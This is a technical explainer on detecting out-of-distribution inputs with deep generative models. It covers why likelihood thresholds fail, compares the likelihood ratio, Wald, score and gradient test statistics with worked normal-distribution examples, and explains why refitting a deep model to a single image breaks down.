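# Why the score test needs no refitting when a generative model checks for out-of-distribution inputs

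## The detection problem as a hypothesis test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the distribution that produced a model's training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution, and all others are OOD. Detection matters because neural networks often give confident wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. A hospital that uses a classifier on scans, for example, would want to flag any scan unlike the training data so that a person can read it instead. Developers usually don't know beforehand what OOD inputs will look like, so they have only in-distribution data for building the detector.

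### Models that give an input a likelihood

A deep generative model is a neural network that defines a probability distribution over inputs such as images. Its parameters $\theta$ are the network's weights, and each setting of them gives a different distribution $p_\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average log-likelihood $\log p_\theta(x)$ of the training examples high, which yields the trained parameters $\theta_0$. For images, the likelihood is normally a density rather than a probability, so a single value means little without others to compare it with.

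Four types of model matter here, and they differ in how they arrive at the likelihood.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, puts an image's pixels in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The exact log-likelihood of the image is the sum $\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$.

A normalising flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible function $f_\theta$ to turn the image into a vector of plain Gaussian noise. The log-likelihood is also exact, and equals the log-density of that vector plus a correction for how much the function stretches space around the image: $\log p_0(f_\theta(x)) + \log|\det J_{f_\theta}(x)|$, where $p_0$ is the Gaussian density and $J_{f_\theta}$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f_\theta$.

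A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder maps an image to a distribution over short codes, and the decoder maps a code back to a distribution over images. Computing the exact likelihood would require integrating over every possible code, which is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images in many small steps, and it generates new images by starting from pure noise. Its training objective gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) explains how to compute the log-likelihood itself at test time, up to numerical accuracy. The method replaces the random noising process with a deterministic flow that has the same distributions at every step, then integrates along that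 flow. Continuous normalising flows, now often trained by flow matching, learn such a deterministic flow directly.

Generative adversarial networks, the other well-known family, offer no likelihood that anyone can readily compute, so they drop out of the discussion.

### Why thresholding the likelihood fails

The obvious way to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs with a generative model is to flag any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold, as Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. The negative log-likelihood is then the OOD score, the number that a detector computes for an input and compares with a threshold.

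*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that a generative model can assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution inputs than to held-out data from its training distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed likelihoods for SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from Google Street View. They reported the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. Held-out photographs came to 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers to 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers.

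The whole histogram for SVHN lies to the right of the one for CIFAR-10, so a few unusual images do not explain the difference in averages. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with PixelCNN and a VAE, and for other pairs of image collections. The reversal between SVHN and CIFAR-10 occurs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood. Much of the later work on OOD detection with generative models, including the work on the score test, began as a response to this result.

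This result still holds for flows, about as strongly as before. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything well below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the inputs backwards. Three papers from 2026 report the AUROC of plain likelihood on the same collections. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon) uses a residual flow, a newer type than Glow. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk) uses a continuous flow trained by flow matching, and *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic) uses a diffusion model. CelebA, in the middle column, is a collection of celebrity faces.

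| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN as OOD | Trained on CelebA, SVHN as OOD | Trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual flow | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.997 |
| Flow matching | 0.105 | 0.179 | 0.980 |
| Diffusion | 0.545 | 0.753 | 0.635 |

The evidence is less clear for diffusion models. The likelihood in the bottom row is close to useless for telling photographs from house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.545, but it is not reversed. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, did report a reversal for a diffusion model, though they took the likelihood from a single denoising step rather than the whole process. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) also describes a diffusion model that generally gives SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Whether the order reverses probably depends on both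 the model and how one computes the likelihood.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) demonstrates the same failure in a diffusion model trained on the much larger images of ImageNet, and Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found it with speech in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Not every pair that failed in 2018 still fails. Glow trained on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) gave higher likelihood to MNIST (handwritten digits), but Kim and Yoon's residual flow separates the two in the right direction with an AUROC of 0.88.

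Järve and colleagues suspected that raw pixels were the problem. They fitted a diffusion model to the internal features of a trained image classifier and obtained an AUROC of 0.869 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories. The pixel-based diffusion likelihood in *DUO* has an AUROC of 0.558 on the same pair. So likelihood can work in some settings, but this remedy needs a good classifier.

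Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Write $P$ for the training distribution, $Q$ for the OOD distribution, $H$ for entropy (roughly, how varied and unpredictable the data are) and $KL$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative. Kim and Yoon start from an identity that Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem had applied to the problem:

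$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = KL(Q\|p_\theta) - KL(P\|p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The left side is the average advantage of in-distribution inputs, and a likelihood threshold needs it to be positive. Even if the model fits its training data perfectly, so that $KL(P\|p_\theta)$ is zero, the advantage can be negative when the OOD data are much less varied than the training data, because $H(Q) - H(P)$ is then negative and can outweigh the mismatch term. For example, house numbers on flat backgrounds are less varied than photographs of dogs and trucks.

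*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) found that autoregressive models, flows and diffusion models gave high density to images that compress well and low density to busy images, even within the CIFAR-10 test set. Lu, Hao and Chen then trained Glow on a single image, the training photograph to which the model trained on the full dataset gave the lowest density. The new model still ranked the test images much as the full model did, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. Because these likelihood rankings depend so little on the training data, they are a poor guide to whether an input resembles that data.

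The same paper gives evidence against a 2018 explanation that SVHN gets higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 because its pixel values have lower variance. Lu and colleagues added noise that raised SVHN's variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet the order of the likelihoods flipped.

### The null and the alternative hypothesis

If the raw likelihood is the wrong number to threshold, a hypothesis test is the standard statistical way to find a better one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) first applied this approach to deep generative models in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They tested whether new inputs came from the trained model or from some other distribution, about which they assumed nothing, by checking whether the likelihood was unusually high or unusually low.

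Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, gave the problem a more specific, parametric form. Take new inputs $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_n$ and suppose that they are independent draws from $p_{\tilde\theta}$, a member of the same family of distributions as the trained model, with unknown parameters $\tilde\theta$. The two hypotheses are then

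$$H_0: \tilde\theta = \theta_0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \tilde\theta \neq \theta_0.$$

Under the null hypothesis $H_0$, the trained parameters also describe the new inputs. Under the alternative $H_1$, different parameter values for the same network describe them, and the inputs count as out-of-distribution.

In practice $n$ is nearly always 1, because the system has to decide about each scan or photograph on its own. Textbook treatments of these tests rely on large samples, where errors average out and the statistics follow known distributions. With one input there is nothing to average, which affects much of what follows.

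The set-up also assumes that some member of the family can describe the OOD input. This is easy to believe for house numbers, because Glow trained on SVHN reaches 2.057 bits per dimension on held-out house numbers, better than the 2.389 it reaches with the parameters learned from photographs. For a corrupted file or an image from a broken sensor, it is less clear which weights, if any, would count as the ones that produced it. The test may still flag such an input, but it can no longer be read literally as a choice between two settings of the weights.

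$H_0$ also differs from the hypothesis people care about, which is that the input comes from the training distribution. Under $H_0$, the input comes from the distribution the model learned. The two distributions are never quite the same, so $H_0$ is, strictly speaking, slightly false even for an ordinary photograph.

The usual fix is to calibrate the test on real data. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one. Bergamin and colleagues estimate it from held-out in-distribution data. For $n = 1$, they compute the statistic for every held-out example and find the fraction that exceed the new input's value. If 50 of 5,000 held-out photographs have a larger statistic, the p-value is about 0.01. Flagging every input with a p-value below 0.01 should then raise a false alarm on about one ordinary input in a hundred, even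 if the model is flawed. This calculation uses no OOD examples. Computing the AUROC does require them, so it can be used to compare detectors in the laboratory but not to choose a threshold.

### The score and the three classical statistics

With the new inputs held fixed, their log-likelihood is a function of the parameters, $\ell(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_n)$. The refitted parameters, $\hat\theta$, maximise this function, so they best describe the new inputs without regard to the training data.

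The score is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the new inputs, $\nabla\ell(\theta)$. It has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the log-likelihood changes with that parameter. A score near zero at $\theta_0$ means that no small adjustment to the parameters would make the new inputs much more likely.

How large a score is surprising depends on how much the score normally varies, and the Fisher information matrix measures this:

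$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[\nabla\ell(\theta)\,\nabla\ell(\theta)^\top\big].$$

The Fisher information matrix is an average over inputs drawn from the model itself, so it does not depend on the input being tested. Fisher information is high in directions where the score varies widely across ordinary inputs.

For example, if the model is a normal distribution with known standard deviation $\sigma$ and unknown mean $\theta$, the score at $\theta_0$ for one input $x$ is $(x - \theta_0)/\sigma^2$, and the Fisher information is $1/\sigma^2$. The refitted mean $\hat\theta$ is $x$.

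"Score" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. In work on diffusion models, it is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which gives a direction for changing the image to make it more likely. Järve and colleagues use this meaning. Dauncey and colleagues refer to "score-based diffusion models" and, a page later, call the gradient with respect to the parameters the score. The score test involves only the parameter gradient, which has as many entries as the network has weights, often millions. The input gradient for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries. Both gradients differ from an OOD score, which is a single number.

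Three classical statistics measure how strongly the new inputs favor parameters other than $\theta_0$. The statistician C. R. Rao, who devised one of them, later called them the "Holy Trinity". For all three, a larger value is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

The likelihood ratio statistic, from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in 1928, is twice the gain in log-likelihood from replacing the trained parameters by the refitted ones:

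$$S_{LR} = 2\big(\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta_0)\big).$$

Papers on OOD detection also use the name "likelihood ratio" for comparisons between two separately trained models, which is a different thing.

The Wald statistic, from Abraham Wald in 1943, is the squared distance between the trained and the refitted parameters, with the Fisher information as the weight for each direction:

$$S_W = (\hat\theta - \theta_0)^\top I(\hat\theta)\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0).$$

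The score statistic, from Rao in 1948, is the squared length of the score at the trained parameters, weighted by the inverse of the Fisher information so that directions in which the score always varies a lot count for less:

$$S_S = \nabla\ell(\theta_0)^\top I(\theta_0)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_0).$$

For the bell curve, the score statistic is $\big((x - \theta_0)/\sigma\big)^2$, the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the trained mean. Unlike the formulas for the likelihood ratio and Wald statistics, the formula for the score statistic does not contain the refitted parameters $\hat\theta$.

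## What each statistic needs for a new input

The three formulas require very different amounts of work for each new photograph. Buse (1982), in *The Likelihood Ratio, Wald, and Lagrange Multiplier Tests*, explains the difference using a hill. ("Lagrange multiplier test" is the econometricians' name for the score test.) The hill's height is the log-likelihood of the new input, and each point on the ground beneath it is a setting of the parameters. The refitted parameters $\hat\theta$ lie under the summit, and the trained parameters $\theta_0$ lie under a marked point on the slope. Each statistic is a way of working out how far the marked point is below the summit.

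With the likelihood ratio statistic, the surveyor measures the height at the summit and at the marked point and takes the difference. With the Wald statistic, the surveyor visits only the summit and estimates the difference from the horizontal distance to the marked point and how sharply the hill curves at the top. With the score statistic, the surveyor visits only the marked point and estimates the remaining climb from the slope there and how quickly the slope changes.

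If two hills have summits at the same horizontal distance from the marked point, the more sharply curved one drops further between its summit and that point, so the Wald statistic multiplies the squared distance by the curvature. If two hills have the same slope at the marked point, the more sharply curved one levels off sooner and its summit is closer, so the score statistic divides the squared slope by the curvature. The standard formulas measure curvature with the Fisher information, which is the average curvature over inputs drawn from the model, rather than the curvature of the individual hill.

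### The recipes

In many textbook problems, the null hypothesis $H_0$ leaves some parameters free, and the statistician has to estimate them before testing. Rodríguez writes in *Tests of Hypotheses*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, that the likelihood ratio test requires fitting two models, the Wald test one, and the score test "sometimes no model at all". The score test needs no further fitting in OOD detection, because $H_0$ fixes every weight at the value found in training.

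To compute the likelihood ratio statistic, one runs the new input through the trained model to get $\ell(\theta_0)$, then refits the model to that input to get the maximum, $\ell(\hat\theta)$. Only the value of the maximum matters, so if two settings of the weights reach it, either will do.

The Wald statistic requires the value of every weight in $\hat\theta$, the point where the likelihood is highest. It also requires the Fisher information matrix at $\hat\theta$, which is an average over inputs drawn from the refitted model. Each test input leads to its own refitted model, so this matrix must be recomputed for each one.

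The score statistic requires the gradient of the log-likelihood and the Fisher information matrix, both evaluated at $\theta_0$. Only the gradient changes from one input to the next.

| Statistic | Needed at $\theta_0$ | Needed at $\hat\theta$ | Work for each new input | One-off work before calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Height | Height | A refit and two likelihoods | None |
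| Wald | Position | Position and Fisher information | A refit and a new Fisher information matrix | None |
| Score | Slope and Fisher information | Nothing | One gradient and its weighted squared length | Fisher information and its inverse |
| Gradient (below) | Slope and position | Position | A refit, one gradient and a dot product | None |

Calibration widens the gap in computation between the two statistics. A p-value from held-out data requires the statistic for every held-out example, so a detector with 5,000 calibration photographs needs 5,000 refits before it can test its first new input if it uses the likelihood ratio statistic, and 5,000 gradients if it uses the score statistic. The score statistic also needs the Fisher information, which takes a lot of computation for a large network because the full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, but the developer computes it only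 once.

### Terrell's gradient statistic

A fourth statistic looks so much like the score statistic that the two are easy to mix up. George Terrell proposed the gradient statistic in 2002:

$$S_G = \nabla\ell(\theta_0)^\top(\hat\theta - \theta_0).$$

The gradient statistic multiplies the score at the trained parameters by the difference between the refitted and trained parameters. Lemonte and Ferrari (2010), in *The local power of the gradient test*, stress the simplicity of this formula, which contains no information matrix. Rao himself found it attractive for that reason. In a regression with a handful of parameters, software finds $\hat\theta$ in a moment, while the information matrix may take pages of algebra, so avoiding the matrix saves work. The gradient statistic suits a deep generative model less well, because it avoids a matrix that could be computed once but still requires a refit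 for every new input.

A plot of the score against the parameter shows how the gradient statistic relates to the others. For a single parameter, the curve starts at some height at $\theta_0$ and reaches zero at $\hat\theta$, where the log-likelihood is flat. *Wald, score, LRT* (2019) explains that the likelihood ratio statistic is twice the area under this curve. The gradient statistic is the area of the rectangle with the same base and starting height. If the curve is a straight line, the area under it is half the rectangle, so the two statistics are equal.

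The gradient statistic can also be negative, which is awkward for a measure of evidence. This happens when the straight path from the marked point to the summit starts downhill. Terrell proved that it cannot happen when the log-likelihood is concave, meaning that the hill curves downward everywhere. We cannot assume concavity in a neural network's weights.

### What "only" covers

Bergamin and colleagues listed these four statistics and chose the score statistic because it is the only one that doesn't require fitting another model to the new inputs. They are right about these four, since $\hat\theta$ appears in every formula except the score statistic's.

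Some other OOD scores also need no refitting. Plain likelihood doesn't, and neither does a comparison between two models trained separately beforehand. The typicality test, which Bergamin and colleagues combine with the score test in their detector, doesn't need it either. Avoiding the refit is therefore a reason to choose the score statistic over the other classical parametric statistics, but not over every other OOD score.

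The claim also covers only what the formula requires for each input. It doesn't cover total computation or accuracy, so it leaves open how hard the Fisher information is to get and whether the score statistic gives the same answer as a refit would. Bergamin and colleagues tried to find $\hat\theta$ for the Wald and gradient statistics by taking a few optimisation steps from $\theta_0$. They found the updates very unstable and reported no numbers. This explains why they did not pursue the comparison, but it is weak evidence about refitting in general because they tried only one shortcut.

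### One observation from a normal distribution

A model small enough to refit by hand shows how far the statistics can differ. In this example, the trained model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the new input is one number $x$.

**Example A.** In the earlier normal example, only the mean $\mu$ is free, with $\theta_0 = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, so the refitted mean is $x$ and the score statistic is $x^2$. The log-likelihood is $-(x-\mu)^2/2$ plus a constant, so the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the gain from moving $\mu$ from 0 to $x$, is also $x^2$. The Wald statistic is the squared distance between the two means, $x^2$, times the Fisher information, 1, which again gives $x^2$. The gradient statistic is $x \cdot x = x^2$.

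This agreement arises because the log-likelihood in example A is exactly quadratic and, as Buse points out, three numbers determine a quadratic. The height, slope and curvature at either the summit or the marked point are therefore enough to recover the true vertical distance exactly. The same holds for a linear regression with known error variances and correlations. Bergamin and colleagues use a version with many dimensions and a free mean in each, where the score statistic for one input is the squared length $\|x\|^2$. In these models the score statistic can replace the refit without error, but the refit takes almost no computation anyway.

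**Example B: only the variance is free.** Call the variance $v$. The log-likelihood is now $-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v) - x^2/(2v)$, and the refitted variance is $\hat v = x^2$. The score at $v = 1$ is $(x^2-1)/2$, and the Fisher information is $1/(2v^2)$, or one half at $v = 1$. Putting these into the formulas gives

$$S_{LR} = x^2 - 1 - \ln x^2, \qquad S_W = \frac{(x^2-1)^2}{2x^4}, \qquad S_S = \frac{(x^2-1)^2}{2}.$$

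The next table compares the statistics at two values of $x$. The exact p-values, which calibration on unlimited held-out data would produce, are in brackets. The last column gives the false alarm rate when the cutoff is 3.84, the usual 5% value from large-sample theory, instead of a calibrated one.

| Statistic | $x = 3$ | $x = 0.1$ | False alarms at cutoff 3.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 5.80 (0.029) | 3.62 (0.091) | 8% |
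| Wald | 0.40 (0.54) | 4,900 (0.080) | 39% |
| Score | 32 (0.0027) | 0.49 (0.24) | 5% |

At $x = 3$ the score statistic is 80 times the Wald statistic, and at $x = 0.1$ it is about 10,000 times smaller. Calibration corrects for the Wald statistic's scale by accounting for how often large values occur. For example, 8% of ordinary draws produce a Wald value of 4,900 or more. But calibration does not change how the statistic ranks inputs. A standard normal variable lands beyond 3 in either direction only about once in 370 draws, yet a calibrated Wald test does not flag $x = 3$ as unusual, because more than half of ordinary draws get a larger Wald statistic.

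The likelihood ratio statistic falls between the other two. It is high for both very large and very small $x$, since either can indicate a changed variance, and very small values are common enough to raise its p-value at $x = 3$ to 0.029. The score statistic is high almost only for large values, so it is the best of the three at catching an input that is too spread out and the worst at catching one that is not spread out enough. Its false alarm rate of 5% is a coincidence of this example and may not hold for other models.

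The plot of the score shows why 32 is so much larger than 5.80. At $x = 3$ the curve drops from 4 at $v = 1$ to 0.875 at $v = 2$, then falls slowly to zero at $v = 9$. Twice the area under this curve is 5.80. If the curve instead fell in a straight line from 4 at $v = 1$ to zero at $v = 9$, twice the area would be 32, which is the score statistic. The gradient statistic is also 32 here, and it equals the score statistic for every $x$ in example B.

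Example B also shows why the score statistic should use the average curvature, the Fisher information, which cannot be negative. The actual curvature of the hill at $v = 1$ is $x^2 - \tfrac12$. For $x = 0.1$ this is $-0.49$, so the hill curves upward at the marked point, and dividing by it would give a negative statistic.

Another weakness of the Wald statistic is that its value depends on how one writes the parameter. At $x = 3$, the statistic is 0.40 with the variance as the parameter, 0.89 with the standard deviation, 2.41 with the logarithm of the variance, and 32 with the reciprocal of the variance, even though the family of distributions and the observation are the same. In all four cases, the likelihood ratio statistic is 5.80 and the score statistic is 32, provided that one computes the score statistic with the exact Fisher information. A statistician might argue that the logarithm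 is the natural choice for a variance, but there is no similar argument for the weights of a neural network.

### The Hauck–Donner effect

The tiny Wald value at $x = 3$ resembles the Hauck–Donner effect, in which the Wald statistic shrinks as the estimate moves further from the null value. Walter Hauck and Allan Donner described this effect in logistic regression in 1977. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) revisits their data, which compare two groups of 100 cases each. The first group has 25 successes, and the number in the second group varies. More successes in the second group should mean stronger evidence that the groups differ, but the Wald statistic peaks at about 66 when the second group has 91 successes and falls to about 30 at 99 successes. The likelihood ratio statistic rises from 99 to 142 over the same range.

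This happens because standard software evaluates the information at the estimate when it computes the Wald statistic. As the estimate nears the edge of what the model allows (here, a success rate of 100%), the information there can shrink faster than the squared distance from the null value grows. Yee notes that the effect disappears if one evaluates the information at the null value instead. The score test already does this, so it is immune. The likelihood ratio test doesn't show the effect in these data either.

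In example B, the squared distance at $x = 3$ is $(9-1)^2 = 64$, but the Fisher information is only $1/162$ at the refitted variance, compared with $1/2$ at the trained variance, so the Wald statistic is 0.40. As $x$ grows, the statistic rises towards $1/2$. With the standard cutoff of 3.84, no large value of $x$ would count as unusual, not even $x = 1{,}000$. The Hauck–Donner effect has the same mechanism and causes the same problem, except that the statistic eventually falls instead of levelling off. Evaluating the information at $v = 1$ would turn the Wald statistic into $(x^2-1)^2/2$, which is the score statistic.

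Yee also derived a rough warning sign for models with one parameter. When the effect is present, the Wald statistic is less than about three fifths of the likelihood ratio statistic. The ratio at $x = 3$ is 0.07, which shows that the Wald statistic reflects little of the evidence. A low ratio does not prove that the Wald statistic has begun to fall, and at $x = 3$ it has not.

This matters for OOD detection because the inputs that a detector most needs to catch are the ones whose refitted parameters $\hat\theta$ lie far from $\theta_0$. For those inputs, the information at $\hat\theta$ may be very different from the information at $\theta_0$. So even with unlimited computing power, a developer would have reason to hesitate over the Wald statistic.

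### When there is no summit

**Example C: both the mean and the variance are free.** If the mean is set to $x$, the log-likelihood is $-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)$, which grows without limit as the variance $v$ goes to 0. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and the two statistics that need a refitted distribution can't be computed.

The likelihood ratio statistic therefore diverges for every $x$, including ordinary ones. The Wald statistic along the same sequence is $x^2/v + (v-1)^2/(2v^2)$, which also diverges for every $x$. A detector based on either statistic would give all inputs the same infinite OOD score. If the developer stopped the optimiser early to keep the scores finite, the scores would depend on when it stopped. Deep generative models can have similarly unbounded likelihoods.

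The score statistic never goes near the spikes. At mean 0 and variance 1 the score has two entries, $x$ for the mean and $(x^2-1)/2$ for the variance, and the Fisher information is 1 for the mean and one half for the variance, with no interaction between them. The statistic is

$$S_S = x^2 + \frac{(x^2-1)^2}{2},$$

which is just the sum of the score statistics from examples A and B. It is 41 at $x = 3$ and 0.50 at $x = 0.1$. Its average under the null hypothesis is 2, the number of free parameters. The same is true for any model in which the exact Fisher information has an inverse: by the definition of the Fisher information, weighting by its inverse makes each parameter contribute 1 on average.

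The score statistic in example C is finite, but it gives a detector no information beyond plain likelihood. The expression above simplifies to $(x^4+1)/2$, which depends only on the size of $x$ and rises with it, while the likelihood of $x$ under the trained model falls as the size of $x$ grows. The two therefore put all possible inputs in the same order, and a calibrated detector would make identical decisions with either.

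Surprisingly, the gradient statistic also stays finite, approaching $(x^2+1)/2$ as $v$ goes to 0. But this limit is at zero variance, which the family doesn't include, and an optimiser would only approach it.

### Large samples and single images

The equivalence that textbooks often claim for the three tests applies to large samples, so the statistics can still differ as widely as 0.40, 5.80 and 32. A version of example B with more data illustrates the equivalence.

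Suppose the input is an image with $D = 3{,}072$ pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, and the model treats them as independent normal variables with mean 0 and one shared variance $v$. The trained variance is again 1. All that matters about the image is its average squared pixel value $r = \|x\|^2/D$, which is also the refitted variance. Each statistic is $D$ times what example B gives with $r$ in place of $x^2$:

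$$S_{LR} = D(r - 1 - \ln r), \qquad S_W = \frac{D(r-1)^2}{2r^2}, \qquad S_S = \frac{D(r-1)^2}{2}.$$

| Average squared pixel value $r$ | Likelihood ratio | Wald | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 593 | 1,536 | 384 |
| 2 | 943 | 384 | 1,536 |

For an image drawn from the trained model, $r$ has a standard deviation of about 0.026 around 1, so 1.02 is an ordinary value, and the three statistics nearly coincide there. If $r = 1 + \delta$, the expansion of each statistic for small $\delta$ begins with $D\delta^2/2$. The score statistic has no further terms, while the next term is $-D\delta^3/3$ for the likelihood ratio statistic and $-D\delta^3$ for the Wald statistic. Under the null hypothesis, $\delta$ is typically about $\sqrt{2/D}$, so the shared term stays about the same size as $D$ grows, while the terms that differ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt D$. With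 enough data, $\theta_0$ and $\hat\theta$ are so close that the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic between them.

At $r = 0.5$ the stretch is long, and more data would not make the three statistics agree, because doubling the number of pixels would double all three and leave their ratios unchanged. All three would still flag the image, since even the smallest, 384, corresponds to 19.6 standard deviations. But the ranking of unusual images depends on which statistic is used. The Wald statistic is four times as large for an image with half the expected variance as for one with double the variance, and the score statistic reverses that ratio. House numbers have less pixel variance than CIFAR-10 photographs, so in this toy model the score statistic would be the least sensitive of the three in the direction of the best-known failure of likelihood.

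The formal guarantee has the same limits. It holds the model and its number of parameters fixed while the number of observations $n$ grows, and it covers the null hypothesis and alternatives whose distance from it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Under these conditions, the likelihood ratio, Wald, score and gradient statistics all have the same limiting distribution. Under the null hypothesis, that distribution is chi-squared, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables with one term per parameter. Rodríguez lists some conditions for these asymptotic results. The true parameter must not lie on the edge of the allowed range, and the log-likelihood must have three derivatives, the third of them bounded. Buse adds that when the log-likelihood has several peaks, the null value must be close enough to the highest one for the hill picture to work.

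Lemonte and Ferrari looked at what remains when $n$ is large but finite, by comparing the tests' power, the probability of detecting a true departure from the null. No test won everywhere. For a normal mean, all four had equal power to the accuracy of the calculation. For a normal variance somewhat above its null value, the score test beat the likelihood ratio test and the likelihood ratio test beat the Wald test, with the order reversed for a variance below it. This is the same order as the values in example B. (Lemonte and Ferrari also rank the gradient test above the score test for the variance. This looks like a slip, since the two statistics are algebraically identical there.)

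A fairly ordinary sample can be too small for the tests to agree. Rodríguez works through an example with 20 observations from a geometric distribution, whose only parameter is the success probability. The observations average 3, and the null hypothesis sets the probability at 0.15. The likelihood ratio statistic is 5.4, the Wald statistic is 4.27 and the score statistic is 3.76. With a cutoff of 3.84, the likelihood ratio and Wald tests reject the null hypothesis, but the score test narrowly accepts it.

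Those 20 observations all informed one parameter. In the image example, 3,072 pixels informed one shared variance, which is why a single image could behave like a large sample. If each pixel has its own variance instead, the same image supplies only one observation per parameter, and each statistic becomes a sum of 3,072 copies of the one-observation formula from example B. Under large-sample theory, every statistic should average 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78 for images drawn from the trained model. The score statistic does average 3,072, but its standard deviation is 207. The likelihood ratio statistic averages about 3,903, more than ten of the theory's standard deviations too high, so the textbook cutoff would flag practically every ordinary image. The Wald statistic has no finite average, because a pixel close to zero can contribute an almost unlimited amount.

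A deep generative model is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. It has far more weights than an image has pixel values, the test uses only one image at a time, and many of the images it should flag are far from the null hypothesis. The p-values therefore have to come from held-out data rather than a chi-squared table. The theorem also gives no reason to expect the score statistic to rank images as the likelihood ratio statistic would, even if someone could compute both.

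## Why refitting a deep model to one input fails

When a developer refits a deep generative model to a single image, the refitted parameters $\hat\theta$ may not exist. If the developer runs only a few optimisation steps instead, the result depends on the number and size of the steps. Each image also needs its own optimisation, which is the only one of these problems that a faster computer helps with.

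### Densities with no maximum

When pixel values are continuous, a flexible model can pile its density up on one image, as the two-parameter normal distribution did on a single number, and nothing limits the height of the pile. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved this for VAEs with Gaussian outputs. (Both later worked on the score test with Bergamin and colleagues.)

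The decoder of such a VAE turns a code $z$ into a mean image $\mu(z)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma(z)$, and the model draws an image from the Gaussian with that mean and covariance. To make one image $x$ as likely as they please, Mattei and Frellsen choose weights that give

$$\mu(z) = x, \qquad \Sigma(z) = \exp\big(\alpha\tanh(\alpha\, w^\top z) - \alpha\big)\, I,$$

where $w$ is any fixed non-zero vector and $\alpha$ is a number that grows. The mean no longer depends on the code. Under the usual prior, half of all codes have $w^\top z < 0$. For those codes the tanh approaches $-1$ and the variance shrinks like $e^{-2\alpha}$. For the other half the variance approaches 1.

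Nearly all the density at $x$ comes from the half with the shrinking variance. The log-density there grows by about $D$ for each unit added to $\alpha$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, each unit adds about 4,400 bits, which is more than the whole gap of about 3,300 bits between photographs and house numbers under Glow.

With a large $\alpha$, the model produces near-perfect copies of $x$ half the time and $x$ covered in noise the other half. The construction works for any $x$, so the likelihood ratio statistic is infinite whether $x$ is a photograph of a dog, a house number or television static.

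The theorem requires a continuous code with mean zero and a network that controls the output covariance without a lower limit. A network with one hidden unit is enough. Mattei and Frellsen argue that almost any other architecture without a lower limit on the covariance has the same problem, because neural networks can approximate the functions in the proof. Many VAEs avoid this problem because their developers fix the output variance at a constant. Learning that constant would not be safe with a single image, because the optimiser could set the mean to the image and then shrink the variance.

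When there are many training images, the codes with variance near 1 stop the likelihood of the other images from collapsing, so the blow-up can also happen in ordinary training. When Mattei and Frellsen trained an unconstrained VAE on the Frey faces, video frames of one man's face, the lower bound on the likelihood appeared to diverge while the model generalised worse and worse.

Normalising flows have the same weakness. A flow can subtract $x$ from its input and divide by a small number $s$. This maps $x$ to zero, the most likely noise vector, and the correction for stretching adds $-D\log s$ to the log-likelihood, so each halving of $s$ adds one bit per dimension. *ManiFlow* (2022) describes the general case, in which the correction grows without limit as the flow squeezes the whole space onto a thin surface. Developers usually add random noise to the pixel values when they train a flow.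 Averaging the log-likelihood over that noise restores an upper limit, but refitting to one fixed noisy copy does not.

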